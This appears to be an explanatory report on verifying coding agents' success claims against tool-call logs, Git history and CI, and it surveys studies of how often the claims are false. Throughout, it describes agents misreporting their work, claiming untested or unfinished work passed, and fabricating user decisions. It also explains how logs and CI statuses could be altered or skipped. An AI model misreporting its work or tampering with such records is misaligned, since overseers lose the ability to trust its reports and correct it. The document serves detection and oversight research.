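# Checking coding agents' success claims against tool-call logs and CI results

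## What an agent reports, what its log records and what CI records

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and, when it stops, writes the user a short report on its work. The report usually contains success claims, which are checkable statements that something exists, works or passed a test. Some of these claims are false, often even though the agent did real work.

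*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A user asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported, "This ensures tables exist" before two indexing components try to query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user objected did the agent look inside the routine, which was discarding every piece of SQL (the language of database commands) because each piece began with a comment. Anyone who had opened the changed files would have found the new calls, but the agent had inferred from those calls that the tables would exist, and it was the user's restart that showed they didn't.

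### The agent loop

A coding agent combines a model, which produces text, with a harness, an ordinary program that runs around the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states that the model never runs anything. It emits a request to read a file or run a command (a tool call), and the harness carries out the request.

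Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the model the user's request along with instructions. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model responds with a message that has no tool call, and control returns to the user.

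UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* add the operating system as a third layer and follow one command through all three. The model outputs a request to run the tests, the harness launches the test program, and the operating system executes it. The model then receives the line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" and the exit code 1. A command returns an exit code when it ends, with 0 meaning success and any other number meaning failure. One user request can set off many such commands, each with its own output and exit code.

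Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which the user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model first has the harness run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and requests a second run, in which all three tests pass. Its last output contains no tool call, only a sentence stating that it has fixed the bug and that the three tests now pass. The harness labels the result "success", which here means that the loop finished normally, without an error or hitting a limit on turns or cost.

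No step in that sequence compares the closing sentence with the test output. The two agree in Anthropic's example, but the loop would have ended the same way, with the same label, if the model had skipped the second run and written the same sentence. Developers who want a check at that point have to add one, typically as a hook. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as before a tool call or when the agent tries to stop.

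### Why the report is not a readout of the log

The model writes its report by generating text from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. That text often includes real test output, so the report may well be accurate. But the model composes a summary rather than copying a record, and summaries can be wrong for mundane reasons. *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, a guide for Claude Code users, gives several examples. An agent searches for remaining uses of a function, mistypes the name, finds none and reports that none remain. Or it runs the wrong command, sees no failures and reports that everything passes. Neither mistake requires intent to deceive, though intent would affect how far to trust records that the agent itself could alter.

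Long sessions add another source of error. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness compacts it, replacing older messages with a summary. Codex and Claude Code both do this automatically. An agent that ran the tests early in a long task may therefore write its final report from a summary of that run, because the original output is no longer in its context. Anthropic suggests a hook that archives the full transcript before each compaction, which lets a checker compare the report with the original output.

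Delegation has a similar effect. An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, which works in a separate, fresh conversation. In Claude Code, only the subagent's final response returns to the main agent. The main agent may then report "all tests pass" because the subagent said so, without having seen any test output. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found at least one delegated task in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Their dataset, also called SWE-chat, contains almost 18,000 real sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, and is the source of Yang and colleagues' database case. The developers whose sessions it contains all chose to publish their logs, so it describes early adopters working in the open and may not describe programmers inside companies.

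### Why developers rely on the report anyway

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran. Afterwards they skimmed its change summary, assumed it had largely followed the plan they had agreed with it, and treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Another participant, however, read and approved every line, at least for code that other people's systems depended on.

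Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and the interviews predate current agents by more than a year. The developers tended to hand over small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why watching the agent seemed unnecessary. Watching becomes impractical with longer tasks, so developers presumably rely even more on the agent's report. In asynchronous work, where a developer hands over a task and comes back later, the report may be the only account the developer reads.

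The SWE-chat sessions are consistent with this. Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" for sessions in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, and the share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% some months later. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. That could mean better code or less scrutiny, and Baumann and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Users objected to or corrected the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, but they can only object to problems they notice, and a confident report makes problems harder to notice.

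Review by a second person should catch what the first one missed. It usually happens on a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, with a written description attached. When an agent opens the pull request, that description is another report by the agent. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents from July and August 2026 and found that 56% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and the rate differed sharply between agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed and found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, as did 41% of their refactorings (restructurings meant to leave behaviour unchanged) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human contributors, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The study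 interprets the pattern as triage by perceived risk, and the overall rate of unreviewed merges for agents was falling. Skipping review is still a problem for test changes, because every later report that tests pass depends on them.

It is less clear how much of this is specific to agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates in open-source AI research projects and found that the rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower than for the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Plausibly, a small number of people who submit very many pull requests account for most of the gap.

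Where review does happen, the agent's description may influence it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the descriptions agents write correlate with how much reviewers engage and whether the change gets merged. This may simply be because good work tends to come with good descriptions.

Agents also rely on these reports. An agent that resumes a task in a new session depends on notes from the previous one, and Yang and colleagues point out that a false claim missed on the first reading may never be checked again. In one of their cases, an agent that had just created four task files reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held only 10. The wrong count was also in the notes, in a file called STATE.md, and stayed there until the user asked how the number had jumped.

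### Three records to check a report against

Evdokimova (2026) points out in *“Commit created” — but it isn’t* that an agent's report is model output, and the things it describes exist outside it. Evdokimova manages a competing agent product and so has an interest here, but the observation holds for any agent. There are three main places to look for what the report describes.

The harness writes a session log, which records an agent's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and file edits in order. In Claude Code, the log is a text file on the user's machine, and Anthropic says it contains everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. One developer's notes, *Claude Code Transcript Format* (2026), list what each line contains, such as a timestamp, the working directory, the current branch and a link to the preceding message. A checker can use these records to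 establish whether a test command ran and whether the agent edited the code afterwards. The log also contains the agent's own prose, which doesn't prove its claims. That prose includes any test output the agent has pasted into a message, and Evdokimova advises rerunning the command or reading the raw tool result.

The model does not write the tool outputs in the log, but a command the agent runs could in principle change or delete the log unless a sandbox (a restricted environment) blocks access to it. Anthropic states that only file permissions protect the log, and an agent's commands normally run with the user's permissions. One way to address this is to have software outside the model produce cryptographically signed receipts. Claude Code also deletes the log after 30 days by default.

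A more ordinary problem is that the agent chooses which commands to run, and so determines what the log can record. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. The log accurately recorded what the command printed, but the filter had removed most of the checker's output.

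The repository stores the project's code and history, normally using Git. A commit is a saved state of the project, a diff lists the lines that changed between two states, and a branch is a named line of commits. Agents issue Git commands through the same shell tool that runs the tests, so they can create commits and, where they have the permissions, rewrite a branch. They do not have the same control over the diff, because Git computes it from the files, whatever they report.

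Checking an agent's claim sometimes requires the repository history as well as the session log. In one SWE-chat session, an agent pushed a fix (uploaded it to the shared repository) and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request). The log showed that the push had succeeded, but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so the merged code did not contain it. Entire, the open-source tool that collected the SWE-chat logs, stores each session on a separate branch and links it to the commits that came out of it.

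Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds and tests each pushed commit on a machine separate from the agent's session. GitHub shows the outcome as a status check on the commit. According to GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions*, an exit code of 0 sets the status to "success" and any other value sets it to "failure". What the agent reports doesn't affect this status. GitHub keeps the results for 400 days.

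CI results are not fully independent of the agent either. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it, and an agent working with a developer's credentials may have that permission. A committer can also request that GitHub skip the checks by adding a line to the commit message. GitHub reports a skipped job's status as "Success", so a green mark can appear even if the test never ran.

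None of the three records would have been enough to settle the database case. The log and the diff would have confirmed the edit. CI would have caught the fault only if the project had a test that queried the missing tables. A patient reader could have found the discarded SQL in the routine's source code, but a restart exposed the problem faster. The table lists the questions that can be answered from each record.

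| Record | Who produces it | Can the agent alter it? | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | The harness, during the session | In principle, if its commands can write to the log file; it also chooses which commands run | Did a test command run? What were its output and exit code? Did an edit follow? |
| Repository | Git, on the agent's or developer's command | Yes, by editing files, committing and, with permission, rewriting branches | Which lines changed? Does the commit exist, and on which branch? |
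| CI results | A separate service, after a push | Indirectly, by skipping checks or, with write permission, setting a status | Did the build and the tests pass for this exact commit on another machine? |

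## What counts as a false success claim, and how often checks find one

A success claim is contradicted if the log, the repository or the CI results show that it is false. It is unsupported if they don't contain enough evidence to show whether it is true.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research lab Transluce, gives an example of a contradicted claim. An agent updating a project's integration tests, which check that several components work together, failed to convert one of the tests and deleted it. The agent's reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary for the user contained the line "Integration Tests Converted ✅". If the agent had converted every test, run none of them and reported that they all passed, the claim would have been unsupported rather than contradicted, because the tests might well have passed.

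Whether a log contradicts a claim or only fails to support it often depends on what the claim is about. A complete log with no test run in it contradicts "I ran the tests," which is a claim about the agent's own actions, but only fails to support "The tests pass," which is a claim about the code. If a subagent ran the tests in its own session, the main session's log is incomplete, and a checker that reads only that log will wrongly conclude that nobody ran them.

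Work can also fail without any false claim. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building and modifying other agents. In one task, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had to change the open-source agent OpenHands so that messages arriving after a user cancelled a job would have no effect. The modified program accepted 80 late messages and changed its stored records for each one, and the agent acknowledged the failure in its report. A claim can also be false when the work is correct. In the case of the miscounted task files, the agent had created all four files correctly and only the total in its report was wrong.

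### Overselling, unfaithful claims and overclaiming

Anyone counting false claims has to decide how leniently to judge the agent. Transluce counts what it calls overselling. An agent oversells when a reasonable user who read only its messages would form too favourable an impression of the work, even though the agent's own tool outputs or reasoning contained the accurate information. Contradicted and unsupported claims both qualify, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. But a claim counts only if the agent could easily have made an accurate statement instead (for instance, "I did not run the tests") and the error could affect what the user does next. A claim still counts if the agent later corrects it.

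Yang and colleagues call an agent's claim about its own actions and results unfaithful if the claim is false or unsupported. To apply the label, an annotator must either have evidence against the claim or identify a specific part of it that the log does not establish. The label applies whether or not the agent could easily have known better. It also covers technical explanations, such as naming the cause of a bug without having isolated it.

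Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) give the narrowest definition in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, applies this definition only to claims that the agent has read the files it was supposed to review. If a response leaves some files unmentioned but doesn't claim to have read them all, they label it an "omission" instead. They call both overclaims and omissions misleading.

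This narrow definition is easier to apply because a program can work out from the tool calls which files the agent opened, so a model has to judge only what the final message claims. The other two definitions also require deciding what a user would take a sentence to mean, or how much a piece of evidence proves.

### Where the definitions come apart

Transluce accepts a hedge only if it names the specific gap. Suppose an agent never opened the site in a browser and never ran the test suite, but reports that everything works except that it could not check the browser. The hedge covers the browser, but the agent has still oversold the rest. Similarly, OverclaimBench accepts a caveat only if it discloses that some files went unread, so a remark about not having run the code presumably would not count.

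Yang and colleagues describe a case with a vaguer hedge. An agent had rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding-agent harness, after OpenCode hung on startup. The plugin passed a standalone test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a mock client in place of the real program. The agent reported that OpenCode "should start normally" and would not hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues grant that "should" conveyed some uncertainty, but they counted the claim because of the assurance that followed. Transluce's rubric exempts clearly labelled expectations, so a judge using it might have exempted "should start normally".

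The definitions also disagree about true claims that nobody checked. If an agent reports that the tests pass and the log contains no test run, Transluce counts the claim as overselling even if the tests would have passed. Its rubric is more cautious when nothing in the task required the agent to verify its work. Yang and colleagues say that the absence of a test does not by itself make a claim unfaithful. In one session, an agent reported that `npm install`, a command that installs a JavaScript project's dependencies, had generated a particular file. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command succeeded. The agent never looked for the file afterwards, but the annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates it. OverclaimBench checks only whether the agent did the work it reported. An agent that opens 39 files and claims to have read 40 has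 overclaimed, even if the unopened file has nothing wrong with it.

An agent may also say it verified something that it did not check. Transluce describes an agent that added a "Memories" link to a website's navigation and deployed the change. When the agent requested the dashboard page, it was redirected to the sign-in page and correctly concluded that it was not logged in. Its summary still listed the link's presence in the sidebar under "Verified working". Transluce rates this as overselling, but considers it a close call on which repeated judgements would reach different verdicts. The agent had written the link into the page layout, the deployment had succeeded, and the user could easily check the claim by looking at the sidebar.

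That summary makes two claims. The first, that the link was in the sidebar, is unsupported but probably true. The second is that the agent had verified this, and the redirect in its own log contradicts it. Smyth and colleagues' general definition would cover the second claim, although their benchmark doesn't test for it. A checker that tests only whether the feature works would find nothing wrong.

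### What the false claims are about

To build their classification, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 passages from SWE-chat that earlier researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They could not tell from the log what had happened in 56 of these, and they sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes. Two authors coded the claims independently, and their agreement averaged 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

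| Category | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Misreported quantitative results | 11 | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it |
| | Misreported action history | 13 | An action did not happen as described |
| | Misreported check outcomes | 21 | The output of a check does not bear out the reported verdict |
| Misattributing evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Source attribution errors | 3 | Information came from somewhere else |
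| | Object attribution errors | 13 | The work was done on a different feature or component |
| | Artifact state attribution errors | 12 | The work or result belongs to another version |
| Overstating task success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Overstated completeness | 110 | A required part is missing |
| | Overstated condition handling | 71 | The code fails under a condition the claim covers |
| | Intermediate results as functional proof | 56 | A real edit or check stands in for an effect it does not prove |
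| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Unsupported causal explanations | 25 | A guess at the cause appears as an established fact |
| | Incorrect technical rules | 17 | A stated rule about how a tool works is wrong |

The category totals add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to more than one.

Only 21 claims, or 6.2%, misreport the outcome of a check, the kind of falsehood best caught by comparing "all tests pass" with an exit code. Far more often, the agent had done real work, and often run real checks, but claimed more than they showed. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the user's pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository). In another, the agent raised a service's default limit on search results from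 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. But the website's search requests still specified 100, which overrode the new default.

Errors about versions are rarer but can be harmful. After pushing a fix, one agent reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check did run, but its result was for an older commit, and the new build had not started.

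The 71 claims about condition handling raise a problem for the definition. In one of them, an agent reported that a function filtered certain sessions out of a list. It had written the filter and the tests passed, but under one condition the function returned early and never obtained the list of sessions to exclude. This looks like an ordinary bug accompanied by a description of what the code was meant to do. If it counts as a false report, so would a great many bugs in newly written code. But the user acts on the description, and the agent could have stated which conditions its tests covered, as Yang and colleagues recommend. I think both points hold, so a count of unfaithful claims partly measures the quality of the code.

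How Yang and colleagues selected these cases also affects the proportions. Users challenge what they can see, such as a recurring error message or an unchanged button, and are less likely to notice that a test never ran. The selection also excluded claims that the agent kept defending. The 69.3% is therefore a share of the errors that users noticed and agents admitted, and misreported checks may well be more common among unnoticed errors.

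### How often checks find one

Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample to estimate how common false claims are, and several other teams have also estimated rates. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran coding agents on small prepared repositories and compared their final messages with what the agents had done, at a cost of about two dollars per agent setup.

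| Study | What the rate counts | Material | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports from SWE-chat | 37.24% |
| Transluce | Sessions with overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% (1.8% severe) |
| Transluce | Sessions with overselling | 3,627 of its own sessions | 5.7% (0.1% severe) |
| Smyth and colleagues | Runs that left at least one file unread | 1,140 benchmark runs | 67.9% |
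| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading responses among those incomplete runs | 774 benchmark runs | 80.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports that the record contradicts | 61 benchmark reports | 9 reports (15%) |
| Parikh | Runs in which the final message and the command log conflict in one of three ways | 18 runs for each of 14 agent setups | None for most setups, at most 5 of 18 |

Yang and colleagues drew the 435 reports from 500 randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions, taking one from each where they could. One author checked every claim against the log up to that point, and another verified the labels. This sample is a better guide to frequency than the 339 claims because it did not depend on a user having objected. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 had more than one. The researchers did not count claims as unfaithful if they could not settle them from the log, but they kept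 the reports containing those claims in the total, so the true share could be higher. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

Transluce had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read each session and apply the overselling rubric, which had been refined on 100 random sessions and a small hand-labelled set. For each severe case, Transluce also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue as strongly as it could that no overselling had occurred, then decide whether the verdict should stand. The 34.7% figure did not get the same scrutiny, and it includes close calls like the sidebar link.

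A severe case is either flagrant or has serious consequences, such as untested code going into production under a false assurance. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the question tool was broken and all sixteen questions came back with an empty answer. Each time, the agent claimed the user had made a specific choice. It then committed a file of these decisions for later agents to follow. The user, who had never seen a question, was baffled.

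The rate in Transluce's own sessions was about a sixth of the rate in SWE-chat, so 34.7% can't serve as a general rate for coding agents. Differences in the tasks, the models or the way Transluce's staff instruct agents could explain the gap.

OverclaimBench uses staged tasks instead of real sessions. Each of its five scenarios asks for a review of a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of some mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, with 20 runs per scenario, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five scenarios. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of the 1,140 runs. In 409 of those they claimed a complete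 review, in 213 they didn't mention the gap, and in 152 they admitted it.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the scenarios, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The misses came largely from unread code, not from the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

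Wang and colleagues audited final reports from two kinds of task in their benchmark, building an agent from scratch and improving an existing one. They counted a report as a false success claim only if the agent's own actions, files or feedback contradicted it. Six of 42 reports on new agents and three of 19 on improvements qualified. In four of the nine, the agent claimed success for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another case, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 said that a web-research agent was validated and that all its citations resolved, one round after feedback had shown no matching citations.

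All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are too small to show that such admissions are always reliable, but they suggest that checkers should start with the reports that claim success.

Parikh gave agents a one-line instruction and a small repository with a shortcut that would make the job look finished. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each took the shortcut and reported the job as done in 2 of 12 runs, but most of the 14 setups never did this. Parikh separately compared final messages with command logs, looking for runs where the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2. Only the claim about tests counts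 as a false success claim here, so the rate of those is the same or lower. But an agent with no incidents in 18 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 15%.

### Why the rates differ

Three of the figures are similar, but mostly by coincidence, because the studies count different things. Yang and colleagues report 37%, Transluce reports 35%, and OverclaimBench found that agents falsely claimed a full review in 36% of all runs.

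The rate of false claims depends on whether one counts claims, reports or sessions. The recall and precision that Yang and colleagues give for FaithDetector, their program for detecting unfaithful claims, imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims used to evaluate it, or one in five, were unfaithful. In largely the same set of reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. If those claims had been scattered at random, more than half of the reports would have contained one, so false claims evidently cluster. Transluce found a slightly lower rate than Yang and colleagues, even though it counted whole sessions, including commit messages and pull request descriptions, and a session with several reports has more chances to include a false claim than any one of them. Its exemptions for immaterial errors and for facts the agent could not easily have known probably explain part of the difference.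 The model judge may also have missed the kinds of errors that human annotators caught.

The choice of denominator can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues' nine reports are 15% of all 61 but 22.5% of the 40 that claimed completion.

The definition of a false success claim can reverse a ranking of models. In OverclaimBench, xAI's Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59.0%. But Grok did not mention the gap in another 65.9% of its incomplete runs, and Opus 5 never left it out without also claiming a complete review. If both kinds of response count, Grok misled the user in about 76% of incomplete runs and Opus 5 in 59%, the lowest share of any model. Whether silence about a gap should count as a false claim is debatable in general, but counting it seems reasonable here because the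 prompt had asked about the scope of the review.

Wang and colleagues used a much stricter definition of a false claim. The 50 agents built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on test cases that their builders had not seen, and 20 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues did not count a report that called such an agent complete as contradicted if it accurately described the tests the builder had seen. Some of those claims would presumably have counted as overstated success under Yang and colleagues' definition.

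Harder and longer tasks probably raise the rate. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt that inspired Transluce's study, describes overselling on difficult, long-running work. Greenblatt cautions that this kind of use probably makes the problem both more common and more visible. Smyth and colleagues suggest that doing the work and saying it is done go together on an easy task, but as the task becomes tedious, the work takes more effort while the claim still takes little. If training rewards reports that look successful, models may learn to make the claim without doing the work. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the low rates on Parikh's small repositories.

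OverclaimBench was also designed to elicit overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues enlarged the file sets because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones, and they developed the scenarios mainly by running them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Transluce both depend on SWE-chat and its self-selected developers, so neither independently replicates the other. The two studies may have used different snapshots, because Baumann and colleagues keep adding sessions to the dataset.

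### What developers of the models report

The rate also depends on the model, and the figures from real sessions are already dated because about 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce checked for overselling came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its overselling rate was 34.5%, while the newer Opus 4.7 had a rate of 17.4% in only 46 sessions. Transluce warns against comparing models because people used them for different tasks.

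More recent evidence comes from the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card includes a test in which the model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unimplemented features. The older Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

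Fable 5 did much worse in OverclaimBench than in Anthropic's test, explicitly claiming a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs (73.6%). The two tests probably measure different abilities. Anthropic's test requires the model to report failures that appear in the session it is summarising, while OverclaimBench requires it to identify files it never opened. A model could become very good at reporting failures it has read and remain poor at keeping track of what it hasn't done.

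OpenAI had a similar problem with an earlier model, o3, which claimed to have performed actions that it had not. According to OpenAI's account, which Smyth and colleagues cite, the company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still gave misleading responses in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviours seen in coding work.

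Later models may not follow a steady trend. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This is quite different from an agent falsely claiming, unprompted, that a task is finished. None of these rates covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

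The Opus 5 card, as Smyth and colleagues quote it, includes a more specific warning that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in a separate experiment of 1,200 runs on six Claude and GPT models, with prompts that either required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to delegate opened every file more often than those that could not. When their reviews were still incomplete, they did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

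## Matching a "tests pass" claim to commands, exit codes and edits

"Tests pass" is one of the easier success claims to check, because running tests leaves traces that the model did not write. A checker can extract the claim and its scope, find the test commands in the session log, and read their exit codes and test counts. It then checks whether the tests ran after the last relevant edit and covered everything the agent claimed, and returns a verdict.

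The following session is invented, but each of its faults is common. A project has 412 tests that run under pytest, a widely used test program for Python. The log contains four events:

1. At 10:02, the agent edits `parser.py`.
2. At 10:04, it runs `pytest -k parser 2>&1 | tail -5`. The log records exit code 0, and the output ends with "18 passed, 394 deselected".
3. At 10:06, it edits `parser.py` again.
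4. At 10:07, it reports, "All 412 tests pass."

The option `-k parser` limits the run to tests with "parser" in their names, so only 18 tests ran. The total of 412 looks right only because it includes the 394 tests that never ran. The vertical bar is a pipe, which sends the output, including error messages (`2>&1`), to `tail -5`, which prints only the last five lines. The exit code therefore came from `tail`, not from the test program. The code has also changed since the run.

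### Extracting the claim

The simplest way to find a claim is to search the agent's messages for a fixed list of phrases, as Parikh did. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of why coding agents need supervision, uses a slightly more detailed rule. It counts an agent as claiming success if one of its last three non-empty messages says so (for example, that all tests pass or that the work is complete) and the final message contains no hedge. After one revision, the rule correctly classified 18 of 20 further requests.

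A harness can avoid some of this guesswork by requiring agents to state the claim in a fixed form. In an experiment in *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents ended a task by calling a tool with a `verified` field, which they could set to false if something had prevented them from testing. This field shows whether the agent claims to have verified its work, but not what it verified.

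The checker also needs to know which tests the claim covers. "All 412 tests pass" covers the whole suite, while "the parser tests pass" covers only 18 tests. A bare "tests pass" could mean either. Reading it as the whole suite is stricter and probably closer to what a developer skimming the report will assume, but the narrower reading is fairer if the user only asked for one failing test to be fixed. Tense also matters because "pass" describes the code the agent is handing over, while "passed before my last change" describes an earlier version.

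### Finding the test commands

Next, the checker must identify which logged commands ran tests. *PCM* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents to send each other claims with evidence attached. It requires the command to match, character for character, one that the receiving agent already accepts. The command must also begin with one of 42 known sequences, such as `pytest`, `go test` or `npm test`. This excludes `uv run pytest` and `CI=1 pytest`, which are ordinary ways to run the same tests.

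A checker that reads old logs has to recognize many forms of test command. If its list of accepted commands is too short, it will report that tests never ran when they did. Strict matching suits a protocol, where the sender can learn the accepted form, but the commands in an old log have already been written. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), a study of unnecessary extra work by agents, includes one agent that used `uv run pytest` and another that put pytest inside a shell loop, so that a single tool call ran the same test file five times. A loop returns the exit code of its last command, so if a test had failed on the third pass and succeeded on the fifth, the log would have recorded 0.

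Small differences in how a checker applies such rules can change the results noticeably. *BOBA* measured how often agents ran tests, got a pass on the last run and then claimed success. The original program gave a figure of 61.3%, and an independent re-implementation of the same rules gave 56.3%.

Log formats also differ between harnesses. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, but its parser could read the tool calls of only two, Claude Code and Codex. Those two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps of the experiment. A script that checks only whether tests ran would have flagged none of those steps, regardless of what happened between the test run and the message.

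### Reading the exit code and the counts

In the invented session, the exit code of 0 came from `tail`. By default, a Bash pipeline returns the exit status of its last command, according to *3.2.3 Pipelines* in GNU's Bash manual. `tail` returned 0 because it had successfully printed five lines, and it would have returned 0 even if all 18 tests had failed.

The usual remedy is to turn on the shell's pipefail option with `set -o pipefail`. The pipeline then returns 0 only if every command succeeds. Otherwise, it returns the exit code of the rightmost command that failed. In an example from the tutorial site Baeldung, three piped commands exit with 5, 1 and 0, and the pipeline returns 1. Bash also keeps all three codes in the `PIPESTATUS` variable, so a harness could log each of them.

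Pipefail makes a failing test run count as a failure even when the agent has piped it into `tail`. It wouldn't have changed anything in the invented session, where pytest would have returned 0 for the 18 tests it ran. Pipefail also has no effect on some other commands that lose the exit code, such as `pytest || true`, `pytest; true` and `pytest &`, which are listed in *PCM* and return 0 whether or not the tests pass. It can also cause false alarms with `head`, which stops reading after the first lines of its input. A test program that is still writing at that point may exit with an error, and pipefail then makes the whole pipeline fail even if every test passed.

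The shell that runs the tests must also have `pipefail` on. If a harness starts a new shell for each tool call, turning on `pipefail` in one call doesn't affect the next.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave agents a project instruction file containing an outdated test command, so pytest found no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`, and the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 such runs with Anthropic's model Sonnet, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The smaller model Haiku also discarded the error message in 16 of its 38 runs. The study suggests using `pipefail`, which would make the shell report pytest's error, but didn't test it and notes that it doesn't help when the agent hides the error. The outdated command made no difference to whether the agents fixed the bug, so a claim that the fix worked could have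 been true even though no test had run.

People make the same mistake. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* warns users of its CI service that a build step can pass even when a piped command in it fails. *The test gate that passed a failing build*, rulestack's postmortem on pipes and exit codes, describes a pre-commit check that approved a change CI then rejected.

The test counts provide evidence that doesn't depend on the exit code. Pytest ends its output with a line summarizing how many tests passed, failed, were skipped or were deselected (left out by a filter). `tail` normally keeps that line, while `head` normally cuts it. In the invented session, the output includes that line, and "18 passed" with no failures is good evidence that those 18 tests passed at 10:04, despite the pipe.

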